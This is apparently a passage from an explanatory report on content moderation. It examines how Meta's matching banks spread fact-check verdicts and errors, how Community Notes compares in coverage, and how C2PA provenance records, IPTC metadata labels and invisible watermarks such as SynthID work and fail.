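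The later error rates support that caution. More than a quarter of the matches that Arora and colleagues' system made in use were wrong.

It is unclear whether Meta still sends reworded claims for review. In the United States it has ended the fact-checking programme that would receive them, and the replacement, Community Notes, has limited reach. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

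Meta has also automated more of its moderation in general. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI did half of the company's content review by June 2026. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reported that Meta was still expanding automation in November after blaming system errors for several wrongful restrictions. Neither report concerns claim matching, so they are only weak evidence that Meta now labels reworded posts automatically.

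X reuses a Community Note on other posts only when they contain the same picture or video. If someone repeats a corrected claim in text alone, users have to write and rate a new note.

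## From a match to a label, and how one mistake spreads

A platform needs a rule that turns a match into an action, such as adding a label, showing the post to fewer people or removing it. People usually choose that action once, for the original item, and software repeats it on every copy. A single decision, right or wrong, can therefore affect thousands of posts.

### How an item enters a bank

Meta describes its Media Matching Service banks in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a reply to the Oversight Board last updated in June 2023. The banks store hashes of pictures and videos, mostly ones that break Meta's rules on subjects such as hate speech, dangerous organisations and child exploitation.

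1. Meta finds a post that seems to break a rule and sends it to reviewers.
2. A reviewer decides whether it does and may add it to a bank. One policy can have several banks, each covering a particular section of the rules.
3. Software compares the bank with other posts. Staff can set it to check only new uploads or to search older posts as well.
4. Software applies the bank's action, such as removal, to every match.

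Some teams add items in response to an event, and others fill a bank in advance of a risky period such as an election.

Meta also has "ignore" banks, which hold harmless items that its systems might otherwise remove. A match with an ignore bank keeps the post up and saves reviewers from checking the same picture again. In the dam example, the genuine photograph would belong in an ignore bank and the doctored one in a bank of false pictures. But the two are near-duplicates, so an upload of either could match both entries, and Meta does not explain which match would take priority. Choosing the closer match would be sensible, but it could still fail if someone cropped the genuine photograph, because a crop can change a hash more than a painted breach does.

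Fact-checks follow a similar route. EFCSN's *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on third-party fact-checking* (2025) explains that the label on each copy refers to the original fact-check, and that Meta may also reduce the copy's reach. (The network represents European fact-checkers, many of whom Meta pays, so it has an interest in the programme.)

Fact-checkers can adjust the matching to some extent. For example, they can tell the software to match only whole posts, not the photo alone. This helps with out-of-context images because honest uses of the photo aren't labeled, but the software will probably miss the same photo under a new false caption.

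### What a match leads to

The consequences depend on who gave the verdict. The table combines Meta's reports with the Oversight Board's account of its policies.

| Verdict | What Meta does to the post |
|---|---|
| A fact-checker rates it false, altered or partly false | Adds a notice, and may reduce its reach and stop recommending it |
| A fact-checker rates it as missing context | Adds a notice |
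| Meta finds that it breaks a rule, for example because it is false and likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with voting | Removes it |
| Contributors who usually disagree find a community note helpful | Adds the note and leaves its reach alone |

Meta also warns people before they share a post that has a fact-check notice, and notifies those who have already shared it. It is stricter with ads and, according to Facebook's *Report March 2026* under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, rejects any that are identical or nearly identical to content with one of the four fact-check ratings. Advertisers who repeatedly post false or altered content may also face restrictions.

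Meta exempts opinions and politicians' speech from fact-checking, so some falsehoods cannot enter this system. A politician's false claim about the dam could stay unlabelled while a neighbour's identical claim received a notice.

### How many posts one verdict reaches

In April 2020, each fact-check article led to about 6,700 warnings on average. Meta has since published regular counts for Europe, which are shown below with figures that other organisations have quoted from Meta.

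| Period | Labelled content | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | Over 68 million | Facebook and Instagram, EU |
| July to December 2024 | Over 27 million | Facebook, EU |
| January to June 2025 | About 35 million | Facebook, EU |
| July to December 2025 | Over 17 million | Facebook, EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |

The 2023 figure comes from *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU*, by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), and EFCSN quotes the 2024 figure. The last figure is the most recent and comes from Meta itself. The origin of the 35 million figure is more complicated.

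These numbers are only loosely comparable, because the first covers two platforms and the others cover one. For 2023 and late 2025, at least, they count labelled content that people viewed, so an old post that still attracts viewers can presumably be counted again in the next period. The apparent halving during 2025 could be due to fewer fact-checks, fewer copies, less viewing or a change in method. According to EFCSN's *Recurrent and prominent systemic risks in the EU* (2026), Meta cut fact-checkers' pay by about 25% for 2026, but that came too late to have caused the drop.

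Facebook's latest report contains obvious errors in its national figures. It lists over 130,000 labelled items viewed in Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 inhabitants, and only 2,900 in Latvia. It also lists 450,000 in Iceland and 37,000 in Ireland. Someone probably swapped the figures within each pair, as the two countries are next to each other in alphabetical order. Another table shows that Meta removed more ads in Germany under three policies than it removed there in total. The totals are probably more accurate than the national figures, but they should also be treated with some caution. *Accountability in name only* (2026), a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that the platforms' reports under the code did not match the fact-checkers' experience.

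Meta also reports how often people start to share a labelled post and then abandon the share. In late 2025 the rate was 28.7% in Romania, 49.5% in Germany and 62.4% in Portugal. Facebook said in 2020 that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning label did not go on to view the content. Neither measure has a comparison group. People also abandon some shares of unlabelled posts and scroll past most of what they see, so these figures overstate the effect of the labels by an unknown amount.

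### Thirty-five million labels against 900 notes

Critics of Meta's move to community notes often contrast 35 million labels in the EU with 900 notes in the United States. Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, cited this comparison in her response to the Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion on community notes, and credited it to EFCSN (Poynter, *IFCN director Angie Drobnic Holan comments on Meta and community notes*). The Board's opinion does not contain the comparison.

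The figure of 900 published notes is well supported. *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on community notes* (2025) attributes it to Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer. According to Rosen's figures, contributors had written 15,000 notes by September 2025 and Meta had published 900. That is 6%, the same share the Board quotes from Meta's September 2025 update.

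The 35 million is less certain. It is plausible given the 27 million of the previous half-year, but the executive summary of Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for January to June 2025 does not list it among its main figures, so for now it rests on EFCSN's word. It could also be confused with a figure unrelated to fact-checking. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives 35 million as the number of items that Facebook and Instagram restricted worldwide under local laws in the same half-year.

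Even if both numbers are right, the 35 million are labelled copies, while the 900 are verdicts. At the 2020 ratio of 6,700 labels per article, 35 million labels would come from about 5,200 fact-checks. That is roughly six times the 900 verdicts, in a market with about a third more people. The ratio is old and came from a pandemic, so the estimate is rough, but the gap in verdicts is probably much closer to sixfold than to the 39,000-fold gap between the raw numbers.

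The 900 is also out of date. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports newer figures from Meta. After a year and a half, the program had more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Mündges points out that contributors averaged only 0.036 notes each and worries that people will stop writing if Meta never publishes their work.

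### The Colombian police cartoon

In 2024, Meta's software labelled the genuine photograph of Trump's Secret Service agents because it wrongly matched the photograph to an image that fact-checkers had correctly judged false. A matching system can also label content wrongly when the match is correct, if the matched entry should never have been in the bank.

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon resembling the crest of the country's national police. It showed three officers with raised batons who seemed to be kicking and beating a figure on the ground, with blood beneath the head. Its text included "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

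The cartoon stayed up for 16 months. A reviewer meanwhile put the same image in a matching bank by mistake, and in January 2022 Meta removed the user's post because it matched. Meta first cited its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but cited its policy on violence and incitement instead. Meta concluded that the cartoon broke no rule only after the Oversight Board had selected the case. It then restored the post and others that contained the same image.

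The Oversight Board found that 215 people had appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98% of them had succeeded. Meta's reviewers had therefore decided about 211 times that the cartoon was acceptable, yet it was still in the bank when the case reached the Board. Each successful appeal restored one post, but apparently nothing in the process led anyone to question the bank entry that had caused the removals.

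This case concerned the removal of political satire, not misinformation, but fact-check matching has the same weakness. Suppose that a bank has $M$ entries, that a share $e$ of them are wrong, and that each entry matches $c$ posts on average. If wrong entries attract as many copies as right ones, the number of wrong actions is

$$W = M\,e\,c$$

If 1% of the 7,500 fact-checks from April 2020 had been wrong, those 75 mistakes would have produced about 500,000 wrong labels in a month. The 1% is an assumption, and the true number of wrong labels would depend on whether the mistakes concerned popular posts.

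Better matching does not reduce $W$. A system with higher recall finds more copies of a wrongly banked item and so does more damage. Tests of matching precision usually assume that the original verdict was right, as the test of PIXELMOD did, so they do not detect the problem.

### Alerts, circuit breakers and an unpublished error rate

The Board asked Meta to recheck banked items that attract many successful appeals, limit how long such a recheck may take, and publish error rates for its banks. Meta agreed to work on the first two bank by bank, because different teams run different banks. In its reply, Meta described several safeguards, some of which only a few teams had at the time.

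- Automated alerts run across most banks and detect sudden rises in appeals. Staff then review the items concerned, take wrong entries out and move harmless ones to an ignore bank.
- An "appeals circuit breaker" pauses a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if these are a reasonable share of all the appeals. Reviewers then look at the items again.
- For some established banks, staff pick out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible re-review.

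Meta was also testing a "hygiene sweep" to find patterns in past mistakes, and some teams were working on a tool to tell whether an error came from the algorithm or from a reviewer.

The circuit breaker would almost certainly have caught the mistake with the cartoon, because about 211 appeals succeeded and only four failed. It would be less useful for a wrong entry that matched only a few hundred posts, because few people appeal. In the second half of 2025, Facebook removed over 3.4 million items in the EU and three neighbouring countries under its policies on harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting or censuses. People appealed against just over 3,000 of those removals, or about one in 1,100. At that rate, a wrong entry that removed 500 posts would probably draw no appeals.

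People with a genuine grievance surely appeal more often than that average, since many of the 3.4 million items probably came from fake accounts whose owners had no grounds to appeal. Facebook restored 2,081 items, about two thirds of those appealed. This high success rate is worrying because it suggests that other wrong removals went unchallenged. The median appeal took two minutes in France and four in Germany, so software probably decides many appeals.

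Meta declined the third recommendation. It argued that error rates for individual banks would confuse people without more context, because banks are only one part of a larger system and later steps may correct their errors. The rates do need context, but that is a weak reason to withhold them, since Meta could publish each bank's rate beside the rate for final decisions. In the cartoon case, the later steps also failed to correct the error when the user complained, once at the first review and again on appeal.

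The Board was concerned that Meta did not measure the banks' accuracy for each policy. Meta replied that it regularly evaluates how well banks identify violations, often one bank at a time, but outsiders have no error rate for any of them.

### What appeals against fact-check labels show

Outsiders have appeal figures, including some for fact-checks. EFCSN took the figures below from Meta's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act for October to December 2024. They show how often Meta restored a post's reach after a complaint, with the number of complaints in brackets.

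| Reason for reducing the post's reach | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checked misinformation | 3.3% (76,161) | 10.7% (2,279) |
| Hate speech | 53.7% (9,912) | 81.4% (8,294) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 72.6% (35,059) | 91.4% (293,221) |
| Violent and graphic content | 91.8% (65,441) | 85.7% (9,887) |
| Suicide and self-injury | 74.4% (2,852) | 1.8% (11,156) |

EFCSN concludes that matching based on fact-checks is more precise than other automated moderation because a person assesses the claim before a platform applies any label. The gap is large, and some of it probably reflects better decisions. But a person had also assessed the cartoon, so human review at the start cannot fully explain the gap.

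Who decides the appeal also matters. People dispute a fact-check rating with the fact-checker, who has already researched and published a conclusion and is unlikely to reverse it. In other categories, Meta reviews its own decision, which software often made. The figures also don't measure matching errors, because they combine complaints that the fact-check is wrong with complaints that the fact-checker checked a different post. Even with a figure of 3.3%, there could be many matching errors if people who receive a wrong label rarely complain.

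### When users supply the verdict

Meta no longer has fact-checkers' verdicts to spread to matching posts in the United States, where Community Notes contributors write the corrections. Contributors must be over 18, have an account more than six months old, and have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Each note must link to a source. Meta built its system on X's published algorithm, which uses contributors' past ratings to identify people who usually disagree.

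Notes can reach posts that fact-checkers could not, including those by politicians. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed the notes from the November 2026 midterms, the first nationwide US vote since Meta ended fact-checking there. Politicians received notes, but some of the notes weren't fact-checks, which limits the use of notes for matching. A system can copy "this is false" to every post that makes the same claim, but a note that only adds background may make no sense on another post.

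A note also has milder consequences, since Meta doesn't reduce the post's reach or penalise its author. Users can't add notes to ads. The Oversight Board considers this milder approach an appropriate way to protect free expression. EFCSN objects that people can keep spreading falsehoods without losing reach, or avoid notes altogether by paying to promote the falsehoods as ads.

On X, contributors can mark a note as being about the picture or video itself, and X then shows it on other posts with matching media. Such a note can appear on a new copy as soon as someone posts it, which is a big advantage because first notes are slow. The Board cites two analyses that put their average delay after a post at 65.7 hours and 26 hours. But as with any bank of pictures, the note can end up on an honest post.

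It is unclear how far Meta does the same. The Board says Meta attaches a note to the post it was written for and notifies people who have reposted or commented on that post, but it doesn't mention any step that finds copies.

Meta's figures don't settle the question. The company says it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under US fact-checking. Yet 50,000 notes in a year and a half is only about 90 a day, while in late 2024 Meta applied nearly 150,000 fact-check labels a day in Europe on Facebook alone. If Meta counts labelled copies in both totals, each note must appear on many posts. If it counts only the posts that fact-checkers rated themselves, the comparison leaves out nearly all the labels that matching added. Meta's announcement compared "the daily volume of Community Notes" with fact-checks, which suggests the second reading.

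Meta now plans to extend the change. On 9 September 2026 it announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It hopes notes will eventually make fact-checking there unnecessary, but gave no date, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The article is a report by the news agency AFP, which is one of Meta's paid fact-checkers.

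The Board responded a day later that notes are no substitute, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work. The test also includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, although the Board had earlier recommended leaving out countries with repressive human rights records until Meta could show that it protects contributors' identities.

### How much false content gets a label

For Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, Mantzarlis checked whether posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 also had notes. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had one, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X. The posts without notes included false claims about childhood vaccination, nicotine pouches as a health aid and cheating in New York's mayoral election.

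Meta replied with its claim of twice as many labelled posts, and said that its programme is newer than X's and needs time. Both replies may be true without changing the finding, which suggests that contributors are correcting different posts from the ones professionals choose. The comparison between platforms is weaker, because AFP checked different posts on each, and the posts it chose to check on X may also have been more visible to contributors there.

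Even by X's higher figure, four out of five of these posts have no note, and other measurements of the share with notes are lower. EFCSN cites an analysis by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, which found visible notes on 8.5% of posts that repeated debunked falsehoods about the 2024 floods in Valencia. The Board cites a study of five high-profile accounts that pushed false information during the 2024 riots in the UK. Only one of their 1,060 posts from the height of the unrest received a note, though many of them may have contained nothing false.

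In the 2020 tests of PIXELMOD and Lambretta, these systems matched posts to ones Twitter had already labelled, but Twitter had labelled only a small fraction of the matches. A professional fact-check doesn't guarantee a label either. Cazzamatta's *From moderation to chaos* examined 2,053 debunking articles by 16 of Meta's fact-checking partners in eight European and Latin American countries. The platforms had removed the debunked content in about 30% of cases, but most of the content was still online, often without a label.

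Fact-checkers usually examine a particular post, so much of this unlabelled content was probably the original rather than an altered copy. If so, better copy detection would not have helped, because even the post that the fact-checker examined had no label.

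## Signed records of a file's origin

A matching bank can't catch a new falsehood, because nobody has judged it yet. But if the tool that made a picture attached a signed record of its origin, a platform can read that record at the first upload, before any fact-checker has seen the picture.

The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The coalition calls the records Content Credentials.

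### How a tool signs a file

A camera, an editing program or an AI generator can write a record of a file's origin. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, divides the work roughly as follows.

1. The tool writes statements about the file, known as assertions. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a cryptographic hash of the file, known as the hard binding.
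2. It lists the assertions in a claim, which contains a hash of each one.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key and adds a certificate, which names the key's owner.
4. It embeds the whole record in the file, or stores it elsewhere if the format has no room for it.

A cryptographic hash is designed to change whenever the file does, unlike a perceptual one. Changing a single pixel flips about half of the 256 bits in SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, whereas re-saving a picture hardly changes the 256 bits of PDQ. The hard binding therefore fails after any change to the file, even one that nobody could see.

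If $c$ is the claim, $k$ the secret key and $p$ the public key in the certificate, the signature $s$ works like this:

$$s = \text{Sign}_k(c), \qquad \text{Verify}_p(c, s) = \text{true or false}$$

Only someone who controls the private key $k$ can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key $p$. To check a record, software recomputes the file's hash to detect a changed picture, recomputes the hash of each assertion to detect a changed statement, and tests the signature to detect a changed claim.

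These steps show that the record is intact, but anyone can make a certificate with any name in it. The software therefore also traces the certificate to the authority that issued it and checks whether that authority is on a trust list. Websites use the same kind of certificate, but C2PA (2025) keeps its own list. It introduced the list in January 2024 and now runs it through a conformance programme, which assesses the tools that write and read records. The certificate also gives a security level for how well the signing product protects its key.

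Certificates expire, so a signer can add a time-stamp from an independent authority. The time-stamp shows that the file and its record existed at a given moment, so software can confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the signer used it.

### One picture from generator to platform

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make the picture of the burst dam. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024, and it offers a service that checks files for them. OpenAI's *Content provenance* documents the service's output with an example, in which the C2PA result has the outcome "detected", the validation state "trusted", the issuer "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model "gpt-image" and a creation time on 27 July 2026. A separate result reports whether the file contains SynthID, a watermark in the pixels that can remain after the record is lost. In the example, the service found the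 record but not the watermark, so a platform has to read the two results independently.

A record can be trusted, valid, invalid or not present. C2PA uses "trusted" when the signer traces back to a known trust list, and "valid" alone presumably means the record is intact but its signer doesn't trace back to one. The outcome is "detected" only if the record is trusted or valid, names OpenAI as issuer and includes an action for AI generation. The table applies these rules to the dam picture as it moves from the generator to an editor and then to a platform.

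| Version of the picture | Validation state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original download | Trusted, issuer OpenAI | Detected |
| Cropped in an editor that signs a new record | Trusted, issuer the editor's maker | Not detected |
| Cropped in an editor that leaves the old record in place | Invalid | Not detected |
| Re-saved by a platform that drops the record | Not present | Not detected |

All four versions show the same AI-made breach, but only the original gets a positive outcome. The second row is an inference from OpenAI's rule that another company's record produces "not detected". The information still exists in that version, because the editor's new record should list the original as a "parent ingredient", the standard's term for a direct predecessor. A platform that checked only the latest issuer would miss this history. The standard also has terms for a component, such as a clip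 inside a longer video, and for an input, such as the prompt given to an AI generator.

The history also depends on the editing software, which checks an ingredient's record when adding it and stores the result. The cropped file no longer contains the original pixels, so nobody can use it alone to repeat the comparison between OpenAI's hash and the original picture. A platform that accepts the earlier step is trusting the software's maker to have checked it properly.

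### What a valid record proves

A valid and trusted record proves that a particular signer attached particular statements to this exact file and nobody has altered the file or the statements since. With a timestamp, it also proves that the file existed by a certain date. C2PA says explicitly that its records do not indicate whether the provenance data is "true".

In the dam example, OpenAI's record would establish that the company's software made the picture, which is strong evidence against anyone who presents it as a photograph. A camera's record on a real photograph would not establish that it shows the dam named in the caption. A person can also photograph a fake picture on a screen, and an ordinary signing camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* is meant to detect this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional. As of December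 2026, it covers only still images.

A time-stamp can show that a picture is old, but not that it is new. A photograph time-stamped in 2019 cannot show a dam bursting last night. A photograph time-stamped this morning could still be years old, since anyone with a signing tool can attach a new record to an old file.

A missing record proves very little. Suppose that 10% of the pictures on a platform are AI-made, that 30% of those arrive with a readable record of their origin, and that no other pictures have one. Among the pictures without such a record, the AI-made share is

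$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90} \approx 7.2\%$$

So a missing AI generator's record lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 10% to about 7%. OpenAI warns users not to treat "not detected" as proof that a person made the content. The reverse inference, that a photograph without a camera's record is probably fake, is weaker still. If 1% of real photographs and no AI-made pictures carried a camera's record, its absence would lower the chance that a picture was real from 90% to 89.9%. All these shares are invented, but the inference stays weak as long as most honest files have no record.

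### How records go missing

Most losses involve no intent to deceive. Platforms usually shrink and compress pictures before displaying them, which changes the file's bytes and breaks the hard binding. C2PA acknowledges that platforms that don't support the standard may "routinely" remove or corrupt records in this way. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also lists file conversion and screenshots among the causes. A screenshot is a new file, and the software that makes it doesn't copy the original's record.

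A platform that supports the C2PA standard can avoid losing a file's signed record by checking it at upload and then signing a new one for the version it displays. Otherwise, someone has to find the original record again. C2PA calls a record "durable" if a copy is stored in an online repository and can be looked up using the picture's watermark or fingerprint. In a 2026 test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, fingerprint look-ups mostly failed on screenshots.

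Matching by fingerprint can also attach the wrong record to a file. The doctored dam photo closely resembles the genuine one, so a loose match could display the genuine photo's camera record beside the forgery. C2PA recommends that a person review any record found this way.

Other files never had a record, because the standard is optional. In June 2024 a reporter for the photography site PetaPixel found that Instagram put no AI label on pictures from an online version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The reporter also found that Generative Remove, a new Adobe tool that replaces unwanted objects with AI-made pixels, added no C2PA data at the time. Adobe said it would add records when the tool left its test phase. But anyone can run an open image model without a signing step, so people who want to deceive will always have tools that leave no record.

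### When the signer is wrong

A false record is worse for a platform than a missing one because it can mislead. The best-documented case concerns Nikon, which added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a flaw eight days later. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken, and he later got it to sign an AI-made picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signature was mathematically valid because the camera's own key had produced it.

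Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, declaring them invalid before their expiry dates, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). This affected honest users too, as Nikon told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. That was probably unavoidable, since the flaw had existed from the launch and nobody could tell from a valid signature whether a picture was genuine.

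The revocation also had less effect than it should have. Suspending the service stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already held one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. The public checking tools did not look up revocations by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. When he forced the look-up, the pictures failed the check.

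C2PA recommends that signing tools save proof in the record that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. This helps when the record is checked offline, but the saved proof cannot reflect flaws discovered later. A platform therefore has to request the certificate's current status, and it may have to recheck files it accepted earlier, along with any labels already on display.

A stricter programme has not stopped forged camera signatures. Buchanan (2026) showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that a compromised Android phone can sign AI-made files as camera photographs, even though Google's Pixel Camera app holds the highest security level that C2PA currently defines. YouTube labelled one of Buchanan's forged videos "captured with a camera" until the label disappeared, presumably because staff removed it. A camera signature is still useful evidence when a file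 comes from an ordinary user, since most will never tamper with a phone, but it is much weaker evidence when the file comes from a government or a well-funded group with a reason to forge one.

### IPTC tags and the "Made with AI" label

Some tools use a simpler method and write a label into a picture's ordinary metadata, the descriptive fields that also hold captions and credits. The label is a term from Digital Source Type, a vocabulary published by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for news organisations. One term covers media that generative AI created. IPTC later added another, "Composite with Trained Algorithmic Media", for pictures that AI changed in part, such as by filling in an area or extending the frame.

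A plain tag has no signature or hard binding, so anyone can add, change or delete it undetected. It also disappears in a screenshot. However, any program can read it without handling certificates. According to IPTC, Meta's image generator writes the plain tag, while OpenAI's and Google's put the same vocabulary inside a signed C2PA record. IPTC recommends doing both, since some platforms read only one.

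In spring 2024, Meta began using such metadata to label Instagram posts "Made with AI", and photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reported that one of these was Peter Yan's picture of Mount Fuji, on which he had used a generative tool.

Meta said only that it relied on "industry-standard indicators". In PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024), a reporter uploaded pictures made or edited in different ways to see which ones got the label.

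| Picture | Label? |
|---|---|
| Real photo, one speck of dust removed with Photoshop's Generative Fill | Yes |
| Real photo, the same kind of repair with Photoshop's older tools | No |
| Real photo, lamppost removed with Generative Remove | No |
| Real photo edited with Photoshop's AI-based Sky Replacement | No |
| Picture from OpenAI's DALL-E | Yes |
| Picture from an online version of Stable Diffusion | No |
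| Picture downloaded from Meta's own generator | Yes |
| Screenshot of a picture from Meta's generator | No |

These are single trials, so they give no error rates, but in them the label followed the metadata and had little to do with how much of the picture AI had made. A photograph with one repaired speck got the same warning as a scene made entirely by AI, while a photograph with a new sky got none. Generative Fill wrote C2PA data that named Adobe's AI software, but Generative Remove did not.

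Meta misapplied the label because its rule checked only whether the metadata mentioned generative AI. The metadata vocabulary already had separate terms for creating a picture and for changing part of one. Adobe argued that platforms should apply a label like "Made with AI" only to wholly generated pictures, and show the full record for edited ones. Outsiders can't be certain which fields Instagram read. PetaPixel's tests pointed to C2PA data, but IPTC concluded in 2026 that Instagram examined the plain tag and not C2PA. Software can write both into one file, so the findings may not conflict.

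In July 2024 Meta changed the wording of its label to "AI info" without changing which pictures got it (PetaPixel, *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*, 2024). In September it moved the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI tools had only edited, and kept it in view on pictures that AI had generated.

The September change dealt with the dust speck, but it also makes some misinformation harder to spot. A real photograph of the dam with an AI-painted breach is also an edited picture, so its label would move to the menu too, although its viewers need the warning more than most. Neither Digital Source Type term records whether an edit changed what the picture shows. C2PA's list of actions is more detailed, but software would still struggle to tell a harmless repair from a misleading one from a list like "opened, filled, saved". Comparing the edited picture with its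 original would give better evidence, if the platform had the original.

### Adoption, and the case for relying on records

C2PA published version 2.3 of its standard in December 2025. That version added support for live video and plain text files, and more detailed descriptions of edits such as resizing. Version 2.4 was out by August 2026.

In early 2026, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live uses of Content Credentials. A few months earlier it had described itself as a collaboration of over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals, so the larger number probably includes a much looser group. OpenAI's image tools joined the conformance programme in 2026, and TikTok joined the steering committee in July. By then TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026), but that total combines Content Credentials with watermarks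 and uploaders' own labels. Nobody outside the company knows how many labels came from signed records. The UK government began a trial on some of its own content in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

The best reason to rely on signed records is that a positive result is far more specific than a similarity score. PDQ can match two different pictures that share a layout, while two different files will in practice never have the same SHA-256 hash. A record can also include details such as the tool and the date. It doesn't depend on an earlier verdict, so it is most useful in the hours when a new picture is spreading and fact-checkers have not yet checked it.

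Signed records also help honest publishers prove that something is theirs. If a water authority signed all its notices and platforms preserved the records, an unsigned notice about a burst dam would be suspicious because readers would expect a record. During the dispute over Meta's label, PetaPixel similarly suggested that platforms should mark pictures with evidence of authenticity instead of searching for signs of AI.

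The argument against signed records is that they help least against deception. Someone who wants to pass off an AI-made picture as real can choose a tool that signs nothing, and sharing a file often removes its record. As a result, the pictures that reliably get an AI label may be those from people who used mainstream tools openly. A platform can reasonably use a trusted record as evidence of what the signer stated, but it should conclude almost nothing from a missing one.

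Signed records also raise privacy concerns. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from a report by the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require software that supports C2PA, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. The records in her files could then identify her, even though she used no AI. C2PA's specification strongly encourages toolmakers to let people control what a record includes, but does not require it. Stripping records at upload makes detection harder, but it also gives people like her some protection.

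## Invisible watermarks

Re-saving ChatGPT's picture of the burst dam may remove the signed record that names OpenAI, but it barely changes the pixels. Watermarking software therefore puts the mark in the pixels, changing them slightly in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can read. The mark is then copied along with the picture.

### Two networks that hide and read a pattern

Google's SynthID adds a watermark after an image has been generated, so the same watermark works for any image generator. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two neural networks, an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$, trained together.

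1. The encoder takes a picture $x$ and a message $c$, a string of bits, and produces a nearly identical picture that contains the message.
2. Software makes a random edit $\tau$ to the marked picture, such as a crop, a filter or compression.
3. The decoder estimates the message from the edited picture.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors.

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x,c))),\,c\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, f(x,c)) \le \epsilon$$

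Here $\ell$ penalises wrong bits, $d$ measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. Google trains SynthID separately for the simpler task of detecting whether a picture contains any mark, and the decoder gives a score for this.

Tightening the limit $\epsilon$ makes the mark fainter but also harder to read after an edit. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured this trade-off with PixelSeal, an open watermark. At a strength of 0.1, pixels typically changed by about 0.7 brightness levels out of 255, and the decoder read 90.7% of the bits correctly after JPEG compression. Doubling the strength raised the typical change to 1.3 levels and the share of correct bits to 99.8%.

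Nearly uniform images are hard to mark invisibly, and Gowal and colleagues say that a system can leave them unmarked. Some misinformation could therefore go unmarked, because a plain card with a false claim typed on it is nearly uniform.

### How the threshold sets the false positive rate

A decoder produces a message even from a picture that has no mark. Suppose that the detector expects a particular message of $n$ bits. If the bits from an unmarked picture are fair coin flips, about half will match by chance, and the probability that at least $k$ match is

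$$P(k,n) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 2^{-n}$$

The table shows the result for a 100-bit message and a billion unmarked uploads.

| Matching bits required | Chance for one unmarked picture | Wrong flags per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.8% | 28 million |
| 70 | 0.0039% | 39,000 |
| 74 | 0.000083% | 830 |
| 80 | 0.000000056% | about 0.6 |

For a 100-bit message, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 matching bits almost eliminates false positives, but the detector then misses marked pictures in which an edit has damaged more than 20 bits. Short messages can't achieve such a low false positive rate. With 16 bits, even a perfect match occurs by chance in one unmarked picture out of 65,536.

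The calculation also assumes that the detector checks for one known message. If it tried a million possible messages and accepted any with 74 matching bits, it would find a false match in more than half of all unmarked pictures.

Gowal and colleagues warn that real decoders don't behave exactly like coin flips, so they recommend running the detector on many unmarked images and choosing a threshold that only the permitted share of them exceeds. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no false matches with the 74-bit rule on 85 unmarked images, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 4%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,688 images with no false matches.

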